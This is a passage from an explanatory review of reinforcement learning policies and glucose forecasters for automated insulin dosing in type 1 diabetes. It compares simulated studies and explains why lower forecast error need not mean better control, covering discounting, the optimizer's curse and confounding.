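Suppose that an extra unit of insulin increases the reward by 10 an hour from now, because high glucose comes down sooner, but causes a low that reduces the reward by 50 four hours from now. With a discount factor of 0.99, the benefit is worth 8.9 and the penalty is 30.9, so the extra unit is a bad choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, the benefit is worth 2.8 and the penalty is only 0.3, so an agent that correctly follows its objective would give the unit and harm the patient.

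The effect of a discount factor depends on the length of a step. With a factor of 0.9, a reward four hours away keeps 66% of its weight if the agent makes one decision an hour, but only about 0.6% if it makes one every five minutes. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) used 0.9 with five-minute steps in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Part of their training included 12-step returns, which help the agent learn about later rewards sooner but don't restore the weight that discounting removes. Their controller still did fairly well in simulation. One likely reason is that the agent adjusted only basal insulin, while a standard calculator chose the meal boluses, which limited the agent's ability to cause a late low.

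### Deep Q-networks and fixed doses

A table of Q-values is impractical when the observation contains dozens of glucose readings and doses, because almost every observation is new. A deep Q-network estimates the values instead. It takes the recent data as input and produces one Q-value for each allowed dose. Training minimises a squared error, much as it does for a forecaster:

loss = (reward + γ × best next Q − Q)²

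The network's training target includes its own estimate of the next Q-value, whereas a forecaster's target is a sensor reading. If that estimate is wrong, the network trains towards a wrong answer. Choosing the highest Q-value makes this worse, because the highest estimate is often too high by chance. The network could then choose an insulin dose whose danger it underestimates. Zhu and colleagues use a common remedy called double Q-learning, in which one network picks the next dose and another estimates its value.

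The agent chooses among five basal settings: off, half the person's usual rate, the usual rate, one and a half times that rate, and double. Its input covers the past hour of glucose, insulin and meals. During training, it sometimes picked a setting at random to learn each setting's effect, half the time at first and 1% of the time by the end. It trained for 1,500 simulated days on virtual patients with average characteristics. The researchers then adapted it to each virtual person over another 30 simulated days and tested it for 90.

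They compared it with standard boluses and a pump that stops basal insulin when glucose is low. In ten virtual adults, time in range rose from 77.6% to 80.9% and time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.9% to 2.1%. In ten virtual adolescents, time in range rose from 55.5% to 65.9%. With a version that could also give glucagon, which raises glucose, time in range reached 85.6% in adults and 78.8% in adolescents.

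Five settings work reasonably well for basal insulin, where the useful range is narrow, but badly when the agent must also cover meals. A person who needs 24 units of basal insulin a day gets about 0.08 units every five minutes, while a meal can require 6 units, 72 times as much. Covering that range in steps of 0.08 units would take 73 dose levels. An agent choosing among them uniformly at random would give about 3 units every five minutes on average, or 36 units an hour. Using only a few levels would make exploring easier, but the gaps between doses would be too large for basal insulin.

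Fox and colleagues started with a deep Q-network but abandoned it because they found it impractical to choose dose levels that covered a whole day's needs and still allowed exploration, given the danger of large doses at the wrong time.

### Soft actor-critic and continuous doses

They switched to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can choose any dose within a range. It trains two main kinds of network. The critic estimates the Q-value of a dose, as before. The actor is the policy and outputs a dose directly, so the algorithm doesn't need to compare every possible dose.

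More precisely, the actor produces the centre and spread of a bell curve and draws a dose from it. If the critic gives larger doses near the centre higher values, training moves the centre up, and if it prefers smaller ones, training moves the centre down. The objective also contains a bonus for randomness:

objective = expected total of (reward + temperature × entropy)

Entropy measures how spread out the choice of dose is, and the temperature sets its weight relative to reward. The entropy bonus keeps the actor from settling on one dose too early, so the policy keeps trying doses of similar value and concentrates on one when it is clearly better. Fox and colleagues also cite evidence that such policies do well when part of the state is hidden. After training, they remove the randomness by using the centre of the curve.

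Each patient has their own range of doses. The 30 virtual patients need between 16 and 68 units of insulin a day, so a dose that is ordinary for one could be dangerous for another. A function limits the actor's output to between −1 and 1. Any negative output means no insulin, and 1 means roughly that patient's usual meal bolus. If the maximum is 6 units, an output of 0.5 gives 3 units and an output of −0.3 gives none. This makes zero an easy dose to learn, which suits a controller that chooses a dose 288 times a day and needs large doses only around meals.

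Both choices helped in tests. When the researchers removed the negative half of the range for one virtual child, the share of ten-day runs in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, which they call catastrophic failures, rose from 0% to 6.6%. When they removed the patient-specific scaling for four difficult patients, median risk rose from 9.92 to 11.23. The comparisons are small, but they suggest that a policy's safety depends partly on how researchers convert its output into insulin.

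### The study in 30 virtual patients

A year earlier, Fox and Wiens (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Control*, had tested reinforcement learning on three virtual patients and found no advantage on average. The average risk was 8.56 with reinforcement learning and 8.48 with the baseline. The 2020 study used all 30 virtual patients in Simglucose. Fox and colleagues trained a separate policy for each patient, repeated the training three times, and tested every method for 3,000 simulated days per patient, with random meals and sensor noise.

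The table gives the median results. Risk is the score used to calculate the reward. It equals 25 at either 70 or 280 mg/dL. "Basal-bolus" is an idealised version of ordinary treatment, with a fixed basal rate and a calculated bolus for each meal. The oracle is a policy that receives the simulator's true state, which no real device could access.

| Controller | Meals announced | Risk | Time in range | Time below 70 | Time above 180 |
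|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | No | 8.86 | 71.7% | 1.98% | 24.7% |
| Learned policy | No | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.73% | 26.2% |
| Learned policy, transferred | No | 6.83 | 71.9% | 1.04% | 26.6% |
| Basal-bolus | Yes | 8.34 | 71.1% | 2.60% | 23.9% |
| PID with meal boluses | Yes | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.23% | 18.7% |
| Learned policy with meal boluses | Yes | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.00% | 22.4% |
| Oracle policy | True state known | 3.58 | 78.8% | 0.00% | 21.2% |

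The abstract highlights a drop in median risk of nearly 50%, from 8.34 to 4.24, between two methods that both receive meal announcements. The fairer comparison is between methods that don't receive them, where median risk was 8.86 for PID and 6.50 for the learned policy. This 27% drop is still a clear improvement, and the learned policy without announcements also had lower risk than the two baselines that received meal information.

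The improvement without announcements came from fewer lows. Time below 70 mg/dL fell by 1.25 percentage points, or 18 minutes a day, while time in range rose by only one point and time above range rose slightly. One would expect this from a risk score that penalises lows heavily. The researchers tuned PID for the same score, so the score didn't favour the learned policy alone. But their PID formula lacked the insulin feedback that the MiniMed 670G added, and they didn't test model predictive control. The study therefore doesn't show that a learned policy would outperform a modern commercial controller.

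The abstract also states that total time in hypoglycaemia fell from 4,610 days to 6, which is hard to reconcile with the full results. For the learned policy with meal boluses, the upper quartile of time below range was 0.9%. If a quarter of the runs spent at least that share of their time below 70 mg/dL, that time would add up to about 200 of the 90,000 test days.

The oracle shows roughly how much hidden information raises risk. Knowing the true state lowered risk from 6.50 to 3.58, and adding meal boluses alone achieved about three quarters of that reduction. Unannounced meals therefore seem to be the agent's biggest problem, at least in a simulator without exercise or illness. However, these boluses used exact carbohydrate counts, and real people often estimate carbohydrates poorly.

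The policy learned to respond to meals that weren't recorded in its input. Its insulin delivery peaked about 30 minutes after a meal, compared with about 60 minutes for PID. It also benefited more than PID from regular mealtimes. For one virtual adult who ate identical meals every day, the researchers reduced the standard deviation of mealtimes from ten hours to six minutes. Median risk fell by 24% with the learned policy and by 12% with PID. The benefit would be smaller for someone whose meals vary a lot.

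Training from scratch took 16.5 simulated years per patient, which rules out doing it on a real person. Fox and colleagues therefore tried transfer, copying the networks of a policy trained on one patient to another in the same age group and continuing training there. With no data from the new patient, the copied policy had lower risk than PID's median in just over 40% of test runs. After about half a year of further training, this rose to 59.6%. The complete process used more than two years of data per new patient, which is far less than training from scratch but still impractical.

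The policy's catastrophic failure rate rose from 0% before training on the new patient to 0.5% after 100 simulated days, then fell to 0.22% by the end. Fox and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to dose too aggressively as it adapted.

Later researchers have tried other algorithms and added more safety measures. In *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. They list safety and training efficiency among the obstacles that have kept these methods out of clinical use. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes a newer design in which one algorithm detects an unannounced meal and a learned policy then chooses the bolus. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for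 Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026), a controller that also predicts risk reached 82.0% time in range in virtual adults and 71.6% in virtual adolescents over 14 days. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the controller against the 2020 policy because the meals, patients and starting conditions differed.

### A forecaster and a policy compared

Forecasters and policies often use the same inputs and kinds of network, but they learn differently and their outputs are used for different purposes.

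| | Forecaster | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training data | Recordings of real people | The results of its own doses on virtual patients |
| What guides training | The glucose reading that came later | Rewards, with no correct dose to copy |
| Effect of its output on later data | None, unless someone acts on the forecast | Every dose changes later glucose |
| Delayed effects | The later reading is the target | Q-values link later rewards to earlier doses |
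| Exploration | Not needed | Needed, and dangerous on a patient |
| Result of an error | A wrong forecast | A wrong amount of insulin in the body |

Glucose forecasters and dosing policies can be trained on very different data. Fox (2020) developed both in *Machine Learning for Physiological Time Series*. The forecasters learned from about 550,000 glucose readings from 40 people with type 1 diabetes. Few of them recorded their insulin or meals, so the forecasters used glucose alone. Those readings are enough to learn how glucose usually moves, but without dose records, a policy can't learn from them what a different dose would do.

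Supervised learning can also produce doses. In behaviour cloning, which Fox describes, a model learns from records to predict the dose that a person or device gave in each situation. This requires no reward or exploration. The model copies the decisions in the data, including the poor ones, so behaviour cloning isn't enough for improving on current treatment.

Forecast accuracy is a poor way to judge a dosing policy, because the policy changes the patient's later glucose values. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a deep Q-network to dose insulin and compared it with an LSTM forecaster by RMSE. They report 12.39 mg/dL for the Q-network and give the LSTM's error as 12.87 in one place and 13.87 in another. But if the recording shows glucose at 250 mg/dL and a better dose would have brought it to 150, comparing the two values counts the improvement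 as an error of 100 mg/dL. They also list a time in range of 62.1% for the LSTM, but the LSTM gives no insulin, so this figure can at most describe the glucose values it predicts.

The two methods also handle delay differently. A forecaster trained to predict glucose one hour ahead only has to match the reading an hour later, so it doesn't need to identify whether lunch insulin, a correction dose or exercise caused a low. A reinforcement learning policy has to learn which of its earlier doses made the low more likely, often from rewards that arrive dozens of steps later. This is harder because the doses in between also affect glucose.

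A reinforcement learning agent has to explore, which means giving some bad doses to learn from their results. Forecasting involves no such exploration, and a forecaster's bad predictions during training don't affect the people in the recordings. When Fox and colleagues trained policies from scratch, more than 17% of test runs ended in catastrophic failure at every stage before epoch 50 (1,000 days of training). This figure overstates the danger because the simulated patients couldn't eat sugar to treat low blood sugar, as a real person usually would.

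Errors are also harder to find in a dosing policy than in a forecast. Clinicians can check a forecast against the next hour's readings, but those readings don't show whether another dose would have been better. A neural policy may recommend a dose without showing how much the glucose trend or insulin on board influenced it. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) emphasises this obstacle to clinical trust.

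Small dosing errors can add up. Forecaster B in the previous section was always 12 mg/dL too low, and moving the alarm cutoff corrected for that. But if a policy gives 0.1 units too much every five minutes, it will have given 3.6 extra units after three hours. For a person whose glucose falls 20 mg/dL per unit, that is eventually enough to lower glucose from 120 to 48 mg/dL. The policy will receive the falling readings and may reduce its doses, but it can't remove the extra insulin it has already given.

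## Why lower forecast error need not mean better control

Model predictive control chooses doses by comparing forecasts, but in the most direct simulated comparison, the forecaster with the lowest error did not give the best control.

### From a forecast to a dose

At each glucose reading, the controller goes through the same steps:

1. List several dose plans for the next few hours.
2. Forecast glucose under each plan.
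3. Score each forecast, with a heavier penalty for lows than for highs.
4. Give the first dose of the plan with the best score.
5. At the next reading, discard the rest of the plan and start again.

The controller starts again because the new reading shows whether glucose is following the forecast. *An overview of advancements in closed-loop artificial pancreas system* describes model predictive control as a family of algorithms and credits it with handling meals, exercise and slow insulin absorption.

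Suppose the person from the first section has a glucose level of 110 mg/dL and is about to eat 90 grams of carbohydrate. The table shows invented forecasts for three boluses, scored with the Magni risk function, which Fox and colleagues also used for their reward. The function is close to zero at 140 mg/dL, about 3 at 180 mg/dL and about 50 at 50 mg/dL.

| Bolus | Forecast at 1 hour | At 2 hours | At 4 hours | Average risk, first two forecasts | Average risk, all three |
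|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 200 | 190 | 170 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 6 units | 185 | 160 | 110 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 units | 170 | 130 | 50 | 1.0 | 17.5 |

Over four hours, 6 units is the best dose. A controller that used only a two-hour forecast would give 9 units and cause a severe drop in glucose later. So forecasts need to cover about as long as the insulin acts, but forecasting papers mostly report errors at 30 or 60 minutes.

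The choice of dose depends mainly on the differences between the rows. If every forecast in the table were 10 mg/dL too high, 6 units would still be chosen, although the RMSE would be 10 mg/dL. Persistence forecasts 110 mg/dL in every cell, so it gives no reason to prefer one dose to another, however low its RMSE.

The forecaster with the lowest error can be one that can't represent any effect of treatment. Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, trained a separate network for each of 13 people in a Manchester study and 12 people in the OhioT1DM dataset. At 60 and 120 minutes, every network had a higher error than persistence, which forecasts that glucose will stay at its current value regardless of treatment. The networks forecast one step at a time and then used their own forecasts as input, so errors built up, and the researchers don't claim that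 persistence would beat models that forecast an hour ahead directly.

### A more accurate forecaster that dosed worse

*Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues, 2024) compared two forecasters in the same simulated controller. One was an LSTM, trained separately for each of ten virtual adults in Simglucose. The other was the rule-based forecaster from Loop, an open-source automated insulin system that users set up themselves. It calculates the effects of insulin and carbohydrate separately and doesn't learn them from a training set.

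The researchers first simulated 100 days of ordinary basal-bolus treatment per person. For realism, they added errors of up to 20% to the carbohydrate counts and gave boluses up to 15 minutes early or late. They used 70 days to train the LSTM, 15 to choose its settings and 15 to test both forecasters. On the test days, the 30-minute RMSE was 11.57 mg/dL for the LSTM and 18.46 mg/dL for Loop, and the gap widened at longer horizons.

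The researchers then used each forecaster to choose meal boluses for 100 days per person. After each meal, the controller drew 50 candidate boluses at random, from zero up to the dose that would cover 40% of the person's daily carbohydrate. The forecaster predicted four hours of glucose for each candidate, and the controller gave the one with the lowest total Magni risk, discounting later values slightly. Basal insulin stayed fixed. The table gives forecast errors in mg/dL and median results for control.

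| Measure | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 30 minutes, ordinary treatment | 11.57 | 18.46 |
| RMSE at 30 minutes, candidate boluses | 20.69 | 23.98 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, candidate boluses | 54.06 | 49.91 |
| Time in range | 77.14% | 86.20% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.34% | 2.56% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 17.42% | 10.07% |
| Average Magni risk | 7.36 | 4.95 |

With the LSTM, the virtual adults spent about two hours less per day in range than with Loop, and about 26 minutes more below range. Their time below range also exceeded the 4% limit for most adults. The LSTM did worse on both lows and highs, so it wasn't simply dosing more cautiously or more aggressively than Loop.

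The LSTM was more accurate than Loop at every horizon under ordinary treatment, so testing at a longer horizon wouldn't have revealed the problem. The problem appeared when the set of doses changed. Lee and colleagues split the candidate combinations of carbohydrate and insulin into those that resembled the training data and those that didn't. At four hours, the LSTM's RMSE was 22.73 mg/dL for the familiar combinations and 62.83 for the unfamiliar ones. Loop's was about the same for both, at 48.69 and 50.40. Together with the overall figures, these errors imply that roughly 70% of the candidates were unfamiliar.

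The researchers attribute this to the training data, in which large meals came with large boluses, so the network couldn't separate their effects. This is a form of confounding. The LSTM could forecast well by recognising a normal meal with its normal bolus, but the controller also needed a prediction of what half that bolus would do. Loop's rules already include separate effects for meals and boluses, so they can handle an unusual pair as easily as a common one.

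The experiment covered only ten virtual adults and one kind of controller, which couldn't adjust its dosing until the next meal. A device that revises its dose every five minutes would probably correct some of the LSTM's mistakes. Loop may also have had an advantage, since its forecasts depend on personal settings that are easier to get right in a simulator than in a clinic. Lee and colleagues expect learned forecasters to outperform rules eventually, if researchers train them to predict the separate effects of insulin and carbohydrate.

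### Doses the forecaster has never seen

Ordinary test data contain only the doses that someone chose, so forecast error on those data does not measure accuracy for the other doses a controller has to consider. Giving those other doses also changes the forecaster's later inputs. If the controller starts giving smaller meal boluses and more corrections afterwards, for example, the forecaster's input will within a few hours contain a pattern of glucose and insulin that the person's own dosing never produced, and every later forecast will start from that pattern.

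Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) studied the general form of this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They use "objective mismatch" to mean training a model to predict well and then using it to earn reward, when accurate prediction doesn't guarantee high reward. One test used cartpole, a standard simulated task in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They started with a model whose controller earned a reward of 176, then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to reduce the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, while the model's score for predicting held-out data improved slightly.

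That search was deliberate, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But Lambert and colleagues also trained 1,000 cartpole models in the ordinary way. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when they measured accuracy along the path of a good controller, but there was no clear trend when they measured it across all possible states. Accuracy in states that a good controller never reaches seems to do little to improve control.

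Lee and colleagues suggest that the problem they describe may be smaller with data from automated devices, where insulin doses follow carbohydrate intake less closely. Namazi and Shakeri provide a partial test, because they trained forecasters on simulated patients who used Control-IQ, an automated insulin delivery system. For 20 other virtual adults, each forecaster chose from 14 bolus options: Control-IQ's own plan, or that plan plus an extra bolus of between zero and three times the person's average. Namazi and Shakeri also simulated every option to find the best one.

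The forecasters still picked the wrong option in most cases. Glimmer* did best, picking the right one in 31.25% of cases. ARIMAX, a classical linear model, predicted the direction of an extra bolus's effect correctly most often (85.7%) and had the smallest error in the size of the effect, but it picked the right option in only 6.25% of cases. One possible reason is that risk depends on where glucose ends up as well as on how far the dose moves it. A model can correctly predict that 2 units will lower glucose by 40 mg/dL but be wrong about whether it will fall from 180 or from 100.

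These match rates do not measure clinical safety. The score covered only the first four hours, so it did not penalise a dose that caused low glucose in the fifth, which may have favoured large doses. Picking one particular option every time would have matched the simulator's choice in 47.5% of cases, although the researchers could identify that option only after seeing the test results. The simulator also had information about future meals, which no real controller has.

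### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

A difficulty besides unfamiliar doses is that choosing the plan with the best forecast favours plans whose forecasts are too optimistic.

Suppose that nine plans are equally good and would all leave glucose at 200 mg/dL, where lower is better. The forecaster is unbiased, but its errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 mg/dL. Some plans will look better than 200 by chance and others worse, and the controller picks the one that looks best. The most favourable of nine such errors averages about 1.49 standard deviations:

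expected overestimate of the benefit = 1.49 × 15 ≈ 22 mg/dL

With nine plans, the chosen plan has an average forecast of about 178 mg/dL, but glucose still ends up at 200, a gap of about 22 mg/dL. The gap would be about 8 mg/dL with two plans and about 34 with 50. In practice, forecasts for similar doses share much of their error, which makes the gap smaller. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, the gap for nine plans would be about 11 mg/dL.

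*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the name "optimizer's curse" for this effect to Smith and Winkler in 2006. The effect does no harm in the example because all nine plans are equally good, but it becomes dangerous when a bad plan also has an unreliable forecast.

In another version of the example, eight plans are familiar and equally good, each with a forecast error of 5 mg/dL. The ninth is an unusual dose whose true result is 30 mg/dL worse, and its forecast error is 40 mg/dL. The controller will choose this dose about 18% of the time, because the forecast is sometimes wrong by enough to make the dose look better than all the other plans. If its forecast error were also 5 mg/dL, the controller would almost never choose it.

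Now suppose that the forecaster improves only on familiar plans, where its error drops from 5 to 3 mg/dL. The RMSE on ordinary data falls by 40%, but control gets slightly worse. The controller now chooses the bad dose about 20% of the time, slightly more often than before, because familiar plans are less likely to look better than they are.

Something like this may have happened with the LSTM. Its average four-hour error over all the candidates was only about 8% higher than Loop's, which seems too small to explain a loss of nine percentage points in time in range. But the LSTM's errors were concentrated in unfamiliar doses, and a search through 50 candidates can select those where the error makes a dose look good. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the same risk in reinforcement learning more generally, where an agent may seek out the few states in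 which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. The paper proposes training the model and the policy together on a single objective, so that the model improves where it matters for reward.

The same effect makes a forecaster unreliable for evaluating the doses it helped to choose. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers published in *Management Science* over a decade, all but two of which estimated the benefit of their decisions with a method that has this flaw. It shows that such estimates can be far too high even when the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data come from random treatment assignment and the study uses separate samples. A controller's own forecasts therefore can't establish how much time in range its insulin doses will achieve. Measuring that requires giving the doses in a simulator or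 a trial.

### Comparing a policy with a forecaster

Unlike Lee and colleagues, Taku and colleagues didn't connect their LSTM forecaster to a controller when they compared it with a deep Q-network. They trained on weeks 1 to 6 of the OhioT1DM dataset, validated on week 7 and tested on week 8, and they scored both models on the same four metrics.

| Measure | Deep Q-network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 12.39 mg/dL | 12.87 mg/dL in one passage, 13.87 in another |
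| Mean absolute error | 9.85 mg/dL | 3.69 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 64.06% | 62.10% |
| Average reward | 39.09 | 24.54 |

Taku and colleagues interpret the lower RMSE as a sign that the Q-network avoids large errors, but Q-values are not glucose forecasts, and they don't explain how they convert one into the other. If the RMSE instead compares glucose under the policy with glucose in the recordings, improvements count as errors, and the measure favours a policy that copies each person's own doses.

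Time in range has the opposite problem for the LSTM. If it is the share of forecasts between 70 and 180 mg/dL, a model that always predicts 120 mg/dL would score 100%. A perfect forecaster would only match the time in range that people achieved with their own dosing. The two-point difference in the table therefore doesn't show which model would keep a patient safer. Taku and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the LSTM's reward afterwards and that it may not reflect learning.

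Only the mean absolute error and the RMSE are meaningful for the LSTM, and only time in range and reward for the Q-network, so no row of the table compares the two models fairly. Even if they were judged only on forecast error, the result would be mixed, because the LSTM's mean absolute error is less than half the Q-network's but its RMSE is slightly higher. This suggests that most of the LSTM's errors are small and a few are large.

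The Q-network's results are weak evidence too. The data come from 12 people, and training lasted ten episodes of about 1,000 to 2,000 steps each. At one step every five minutes, that is roughly 35 to 70 days, while Fox and colleagues used 16.5 simulated years per patient for the policies they trained from scratch. Taku and colleagues say that the learning curves levelled off early but did not show full convergence, and they plan to run at least 300 episodes in future work.

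The simulator is a bigger concern because the paper doesn't give equations for how glucose responds to insulin, or report a test against real responses. It describes an environment that used OpenAI Gym, a general toolkit for reinforcement learning experiments, started from patient data and had adjustable settings for insulin sensitivity and decay. The time in range of 64.06% therefore depends on a patient model that readers can't assess.

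The reported glucose level of 80.06 mg/dL is also hard to interpret. The abstract gives it as the mean under the policy, but the methods describe it as the glucose in one simulated state, an hour after a meal and a dose. The policy received the maximum reward of 10 for that state. According to the paper, rapid-acting insulin peaks after 90 to 120 minutes, so glucose of 80 mg/dL at one hour could easily be falling toward hypoglycemia.

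Taku and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by treating the two models as a sample of two. The interval for mean absolute error runs from −32.37 to 45.91 mg/dL, although an absolute error can't be negative. They call that range unrealistic and their statistical confidence weak, and acknowledge that having only 12 participants limits how far the results apply to real-time use. Their conclusion that the system "can effectively personalize insulin dosing" goes well beyond this evidence. A fairer test would dose the same virtual patients in a well-tested simulator, once using the LSTM's forecasts and once using the Q-network, and compare time in range and time below range.

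### When forecasts improve control

Forecasts may still be useful for treatment. Roche's *Glucose predictions can improve glycemic control* (2026) summarises a study by Herrero and colleagues of the company's monitoring app. The app warns of a low within 30 minutes, displays a two-hour forecast and estimates the risk of a low overnight. The researchers tested it on 204 digital twins, simulated patients fitted to real people's records, using 29,929 days of data from the REPLACE-BG trial. One group of simulated users followed standard guidelines with an ordinary monitor, while the other also responded to the app's predictions.

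When these users ate 10 grams of fast-acting carbohydrate after each low warning, average time below range fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, or by about 42 minutes a day. Time in range rose by 3.6 percentage points, and there were 67% fewer low-glucose alarms. Time below range was 2.1% with 5 grams and 0.8% with 15 grams, but with 15 grams mean glucose rose from 151.6 to 159.6 mg/dL.

This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' because the forecast was used differently. The low warning prompts one fixed action, a snack, rather than a search through 50 insulin doses for the one whose forecast looks best. A false warning leads to a little extra glucose, whereas a false forecast in a dosing controller can lead to too much insulin. The study compared having predictions with not having them, so it doesn't show that a more accurate forecaster would do better than a less accurate one. It was also a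 simulation of the maker's own product, and the benefit depends on how closely real users would behave like the simulated ones.

*Evaluating Glycemic Benefits of an AI-driven Glucose Prediction App*, an earlier conference abstract, comes closer to testing the effect of forecast accuracy. It reports on 20 digital twins over 2,458 days. Simulated users gave or brought forward correction boluses when the app's two-hour forecast exceeded 220 mg/dL. In the baseline, they followed a similar rule using the current reading, which amounts to a persistence forecast. The app's forecast reduced time above range from 25.3% to 22.0%, but time below range rose slightly, from 4.2% to 4.4%. When users responded only to the low warning, by eating 15 grams of carbohydrate, time below range fell to 0.46%. The better forecast therefore helped with insulin decisions, but the large reduction in lows came from eating.

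The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* reports on a retrospective study of 249 adult users and 8,158 nights. The odds of low glucose were 20% lower on nights when people used a prediction feature at bedtime. People may also take more care on the nights they check a prediction, which could explain part of the difference.

Forecast-based insulin dosing can also work in people. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* describes a randomised crossover trial of model predictive control in 36 adults, with 12 days on each treatment. Median time in range was 69% with the controller and 61% with an ordinary pump and monitor, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% compared with 3.5%. The researchers had made the algorithm less aggressive than an earlier version. The trial didn't vary the forecaster,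 so it supports forecast-based dosing but doesn't show how much forecast accuracy contributed.

More accurate forecasts should improve control most when the gain in accuracy covers the doses being considered and the full time the insulin acts. *Advanced Hybrid Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) criticizes the linear models in current devices, as Emerson and colleagues do, and adds that they may make decisions late. The controller it presents, from the University of Bern, recalculates a linear approximation as conditions change. If this makes forecasts more accurate for every candidate dose, control should also improve.

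A controller could also avoid the doses for which its forecaster is unreliable. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the LSTM's four-hour error for familiar combinations was less than half of Loop's, so a controller using the LSTM might have dosed well if it had considered only those combinations. However, a controller limited to familiar doses can't move far from the treatment in its training data, even when that treatment is poor. A controller could instead use forecasts only to veto doses that another method proposes. This avoids searching for the plan with the best forecast but still requires a correct forecast for the proposed dose.

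## Why forecasters can get the effect of insulin backwards

A forecaster can get the direction of a proposed dose's effect wrong, as well as its size. Some predict that extra insulin will raise glucose. They can learn this even from accurate records, because people and devices give more insulin when glucose is rising or a meal is about to raise it, so large doses and high glucose tend to occur together.

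### What will happen, and what a different dose would do

An ordinary forecast predicts a person's glucose from their recent data and the dose they took. A controller that compares doses needs a counterfactual forecast, which predicts what the person's glucose would be if the dose were different and everything else stayed the same.

Suppose a record shows that someone has just taken 6 units of insulin. They are probably about to eat, so it is sensible to forecast that their glucose will rise over the next hour. If a controller gives the same 6 units at a random moment, there is usually no meal, and glucose falls. When a controller sets the dose, the dose no longer indicates that a meal is coming.

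*Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) writes the difference in notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The ordinary forecast is p(glucose | dose), the probability of each later glucose level given the dose in the record. The counterfactual forecast is p(glucose | do(dose)), where "do" means that someone sets the dose from outside. The two differ under confounding, when the dose and the later glucose share a cause, such as a meal.

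### A perfect fit with the wrong sign

A small invented example shows how far apart the two answers can be. A person's glucose always starts at 120 mg/dL. A meal adds 120, and each unit of insulin removes 30. The person takes two units with every meal and none otherwise, so the record contains only two kinds of window:

| Situation | Start | Effect of meal | Effect of insulin | Later glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
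| Meal, 2 units | 120 | +120 | −60 | 180 |
| No meal, no insulin | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

A model that receives the insulin doses but no meal data will learn this rule:

later glucose = 120 + 30 × units

The model's error is zero in every window, including new windows from the same person, so no test on ordinary records would reveal a problem. But the model treats each unit of insulin as raising glucose by 30, when it actually lowers it by 30. For a dose of three units with a meal, the model forecasts 210, but the true result is 150. If a controller used this model to keep glucose at 120 after a meal, it would give no insulin, and glucose would reach 240.

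### When recording meals helps

The obvious fix is to give the model the meals as well. Its rule then has two unknown numbers, a for a meal and b for a unit of insulin:

later glucose = 120 + a × meal + b × units

Every meal in the record came with two units and ended at 180, so all the data require is that a + 2b = 60. Many pairs satisfy this:

| a (per meal) | b (per unit) | Forecast for a meal with 2 units | Forecast for a meal with 4 units |
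|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | −30 | 180 | 120 |
| 60 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| 30 | +15 | 180 | 210 |
| 0 | +30 | 180 | 240 |

The first row is the truth, but all four fit the record perfectly. The training method determines which one a model ends up with. For example, ridge regression with a slight penalty and both inputs on the same scale would produce the third row, because that row splits the rise evenly between meals and insulin.

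A single meal with three units of insulin would be enough to determine a and b. Glucose would end at 150, so a + 3b = 30, and the only solution would be a = 120 and b = −30. Recording meals therefore helps only if doses vary for similar meals.

The model can also get the effect backwards when the dose varies for a reason missing from the data. Suppose the person took the third unit because the meal was larger and added 180, but logged it as an ordinary meal. Glucose would end at 120 + 180 − 90 = 210, and the model would again estimate that each unit raises glucose by 30. Illness or stress could cause the same error, since both can raise glucose and prompt a larger dose, and hardly anyone records them.

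*SSM-CGM* (2025), a paper on a glucose forecaster, lists the standard assumptions behind a counterfactual forecast. Consistency means that when the planned inputs match what happened, the counterfactual result is the recorded one. No unmeasured confounding means the recorded history includes everything that affected both the choice of dose and later glucose. The mislogged meal violates this assumption. Positivity means each dose under consideration has some chance of being given in each situation, and the fixed two-unit habit violates it.

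If these assumptions hold, ordinary records are enough. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Blood Glucose Control via Pre-trained Counterfactual Invertible Neural Networks*, use a formula called backdoor adjustment:

p(glucose | do(dose)) = sum over states of p(glucose | dose, state) × p(state)

The formula compares doses only among moments when the person was in the same state, then averages the results, weighting each state by how common it is. It treats the person's state as the only shared cause of the dose and the later glucose. That is true of a simulator if the model receives the simulator's full internal state, but it is much less plausible for a person whose records consist of sensor readings, pump data and a few logged meals.

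### Changing only the insulin

A simulator can show what a different dose would have done at the same moment, which real records can't. Namazi and Shakeri used one for the dosing test in the previous section. They simulated 15 days of ordinary Control-IQ treatment for each of 100 virtual adults and trained their forecasters on 70 of them. For the 20 test adults, they ran 80 four-hour episodes repeatedly, keeping the history, meals and random events the same and changing only the insulin. They multiplied the basal rate by 0 to 4, or added a bolus of zero to three times the person's average.

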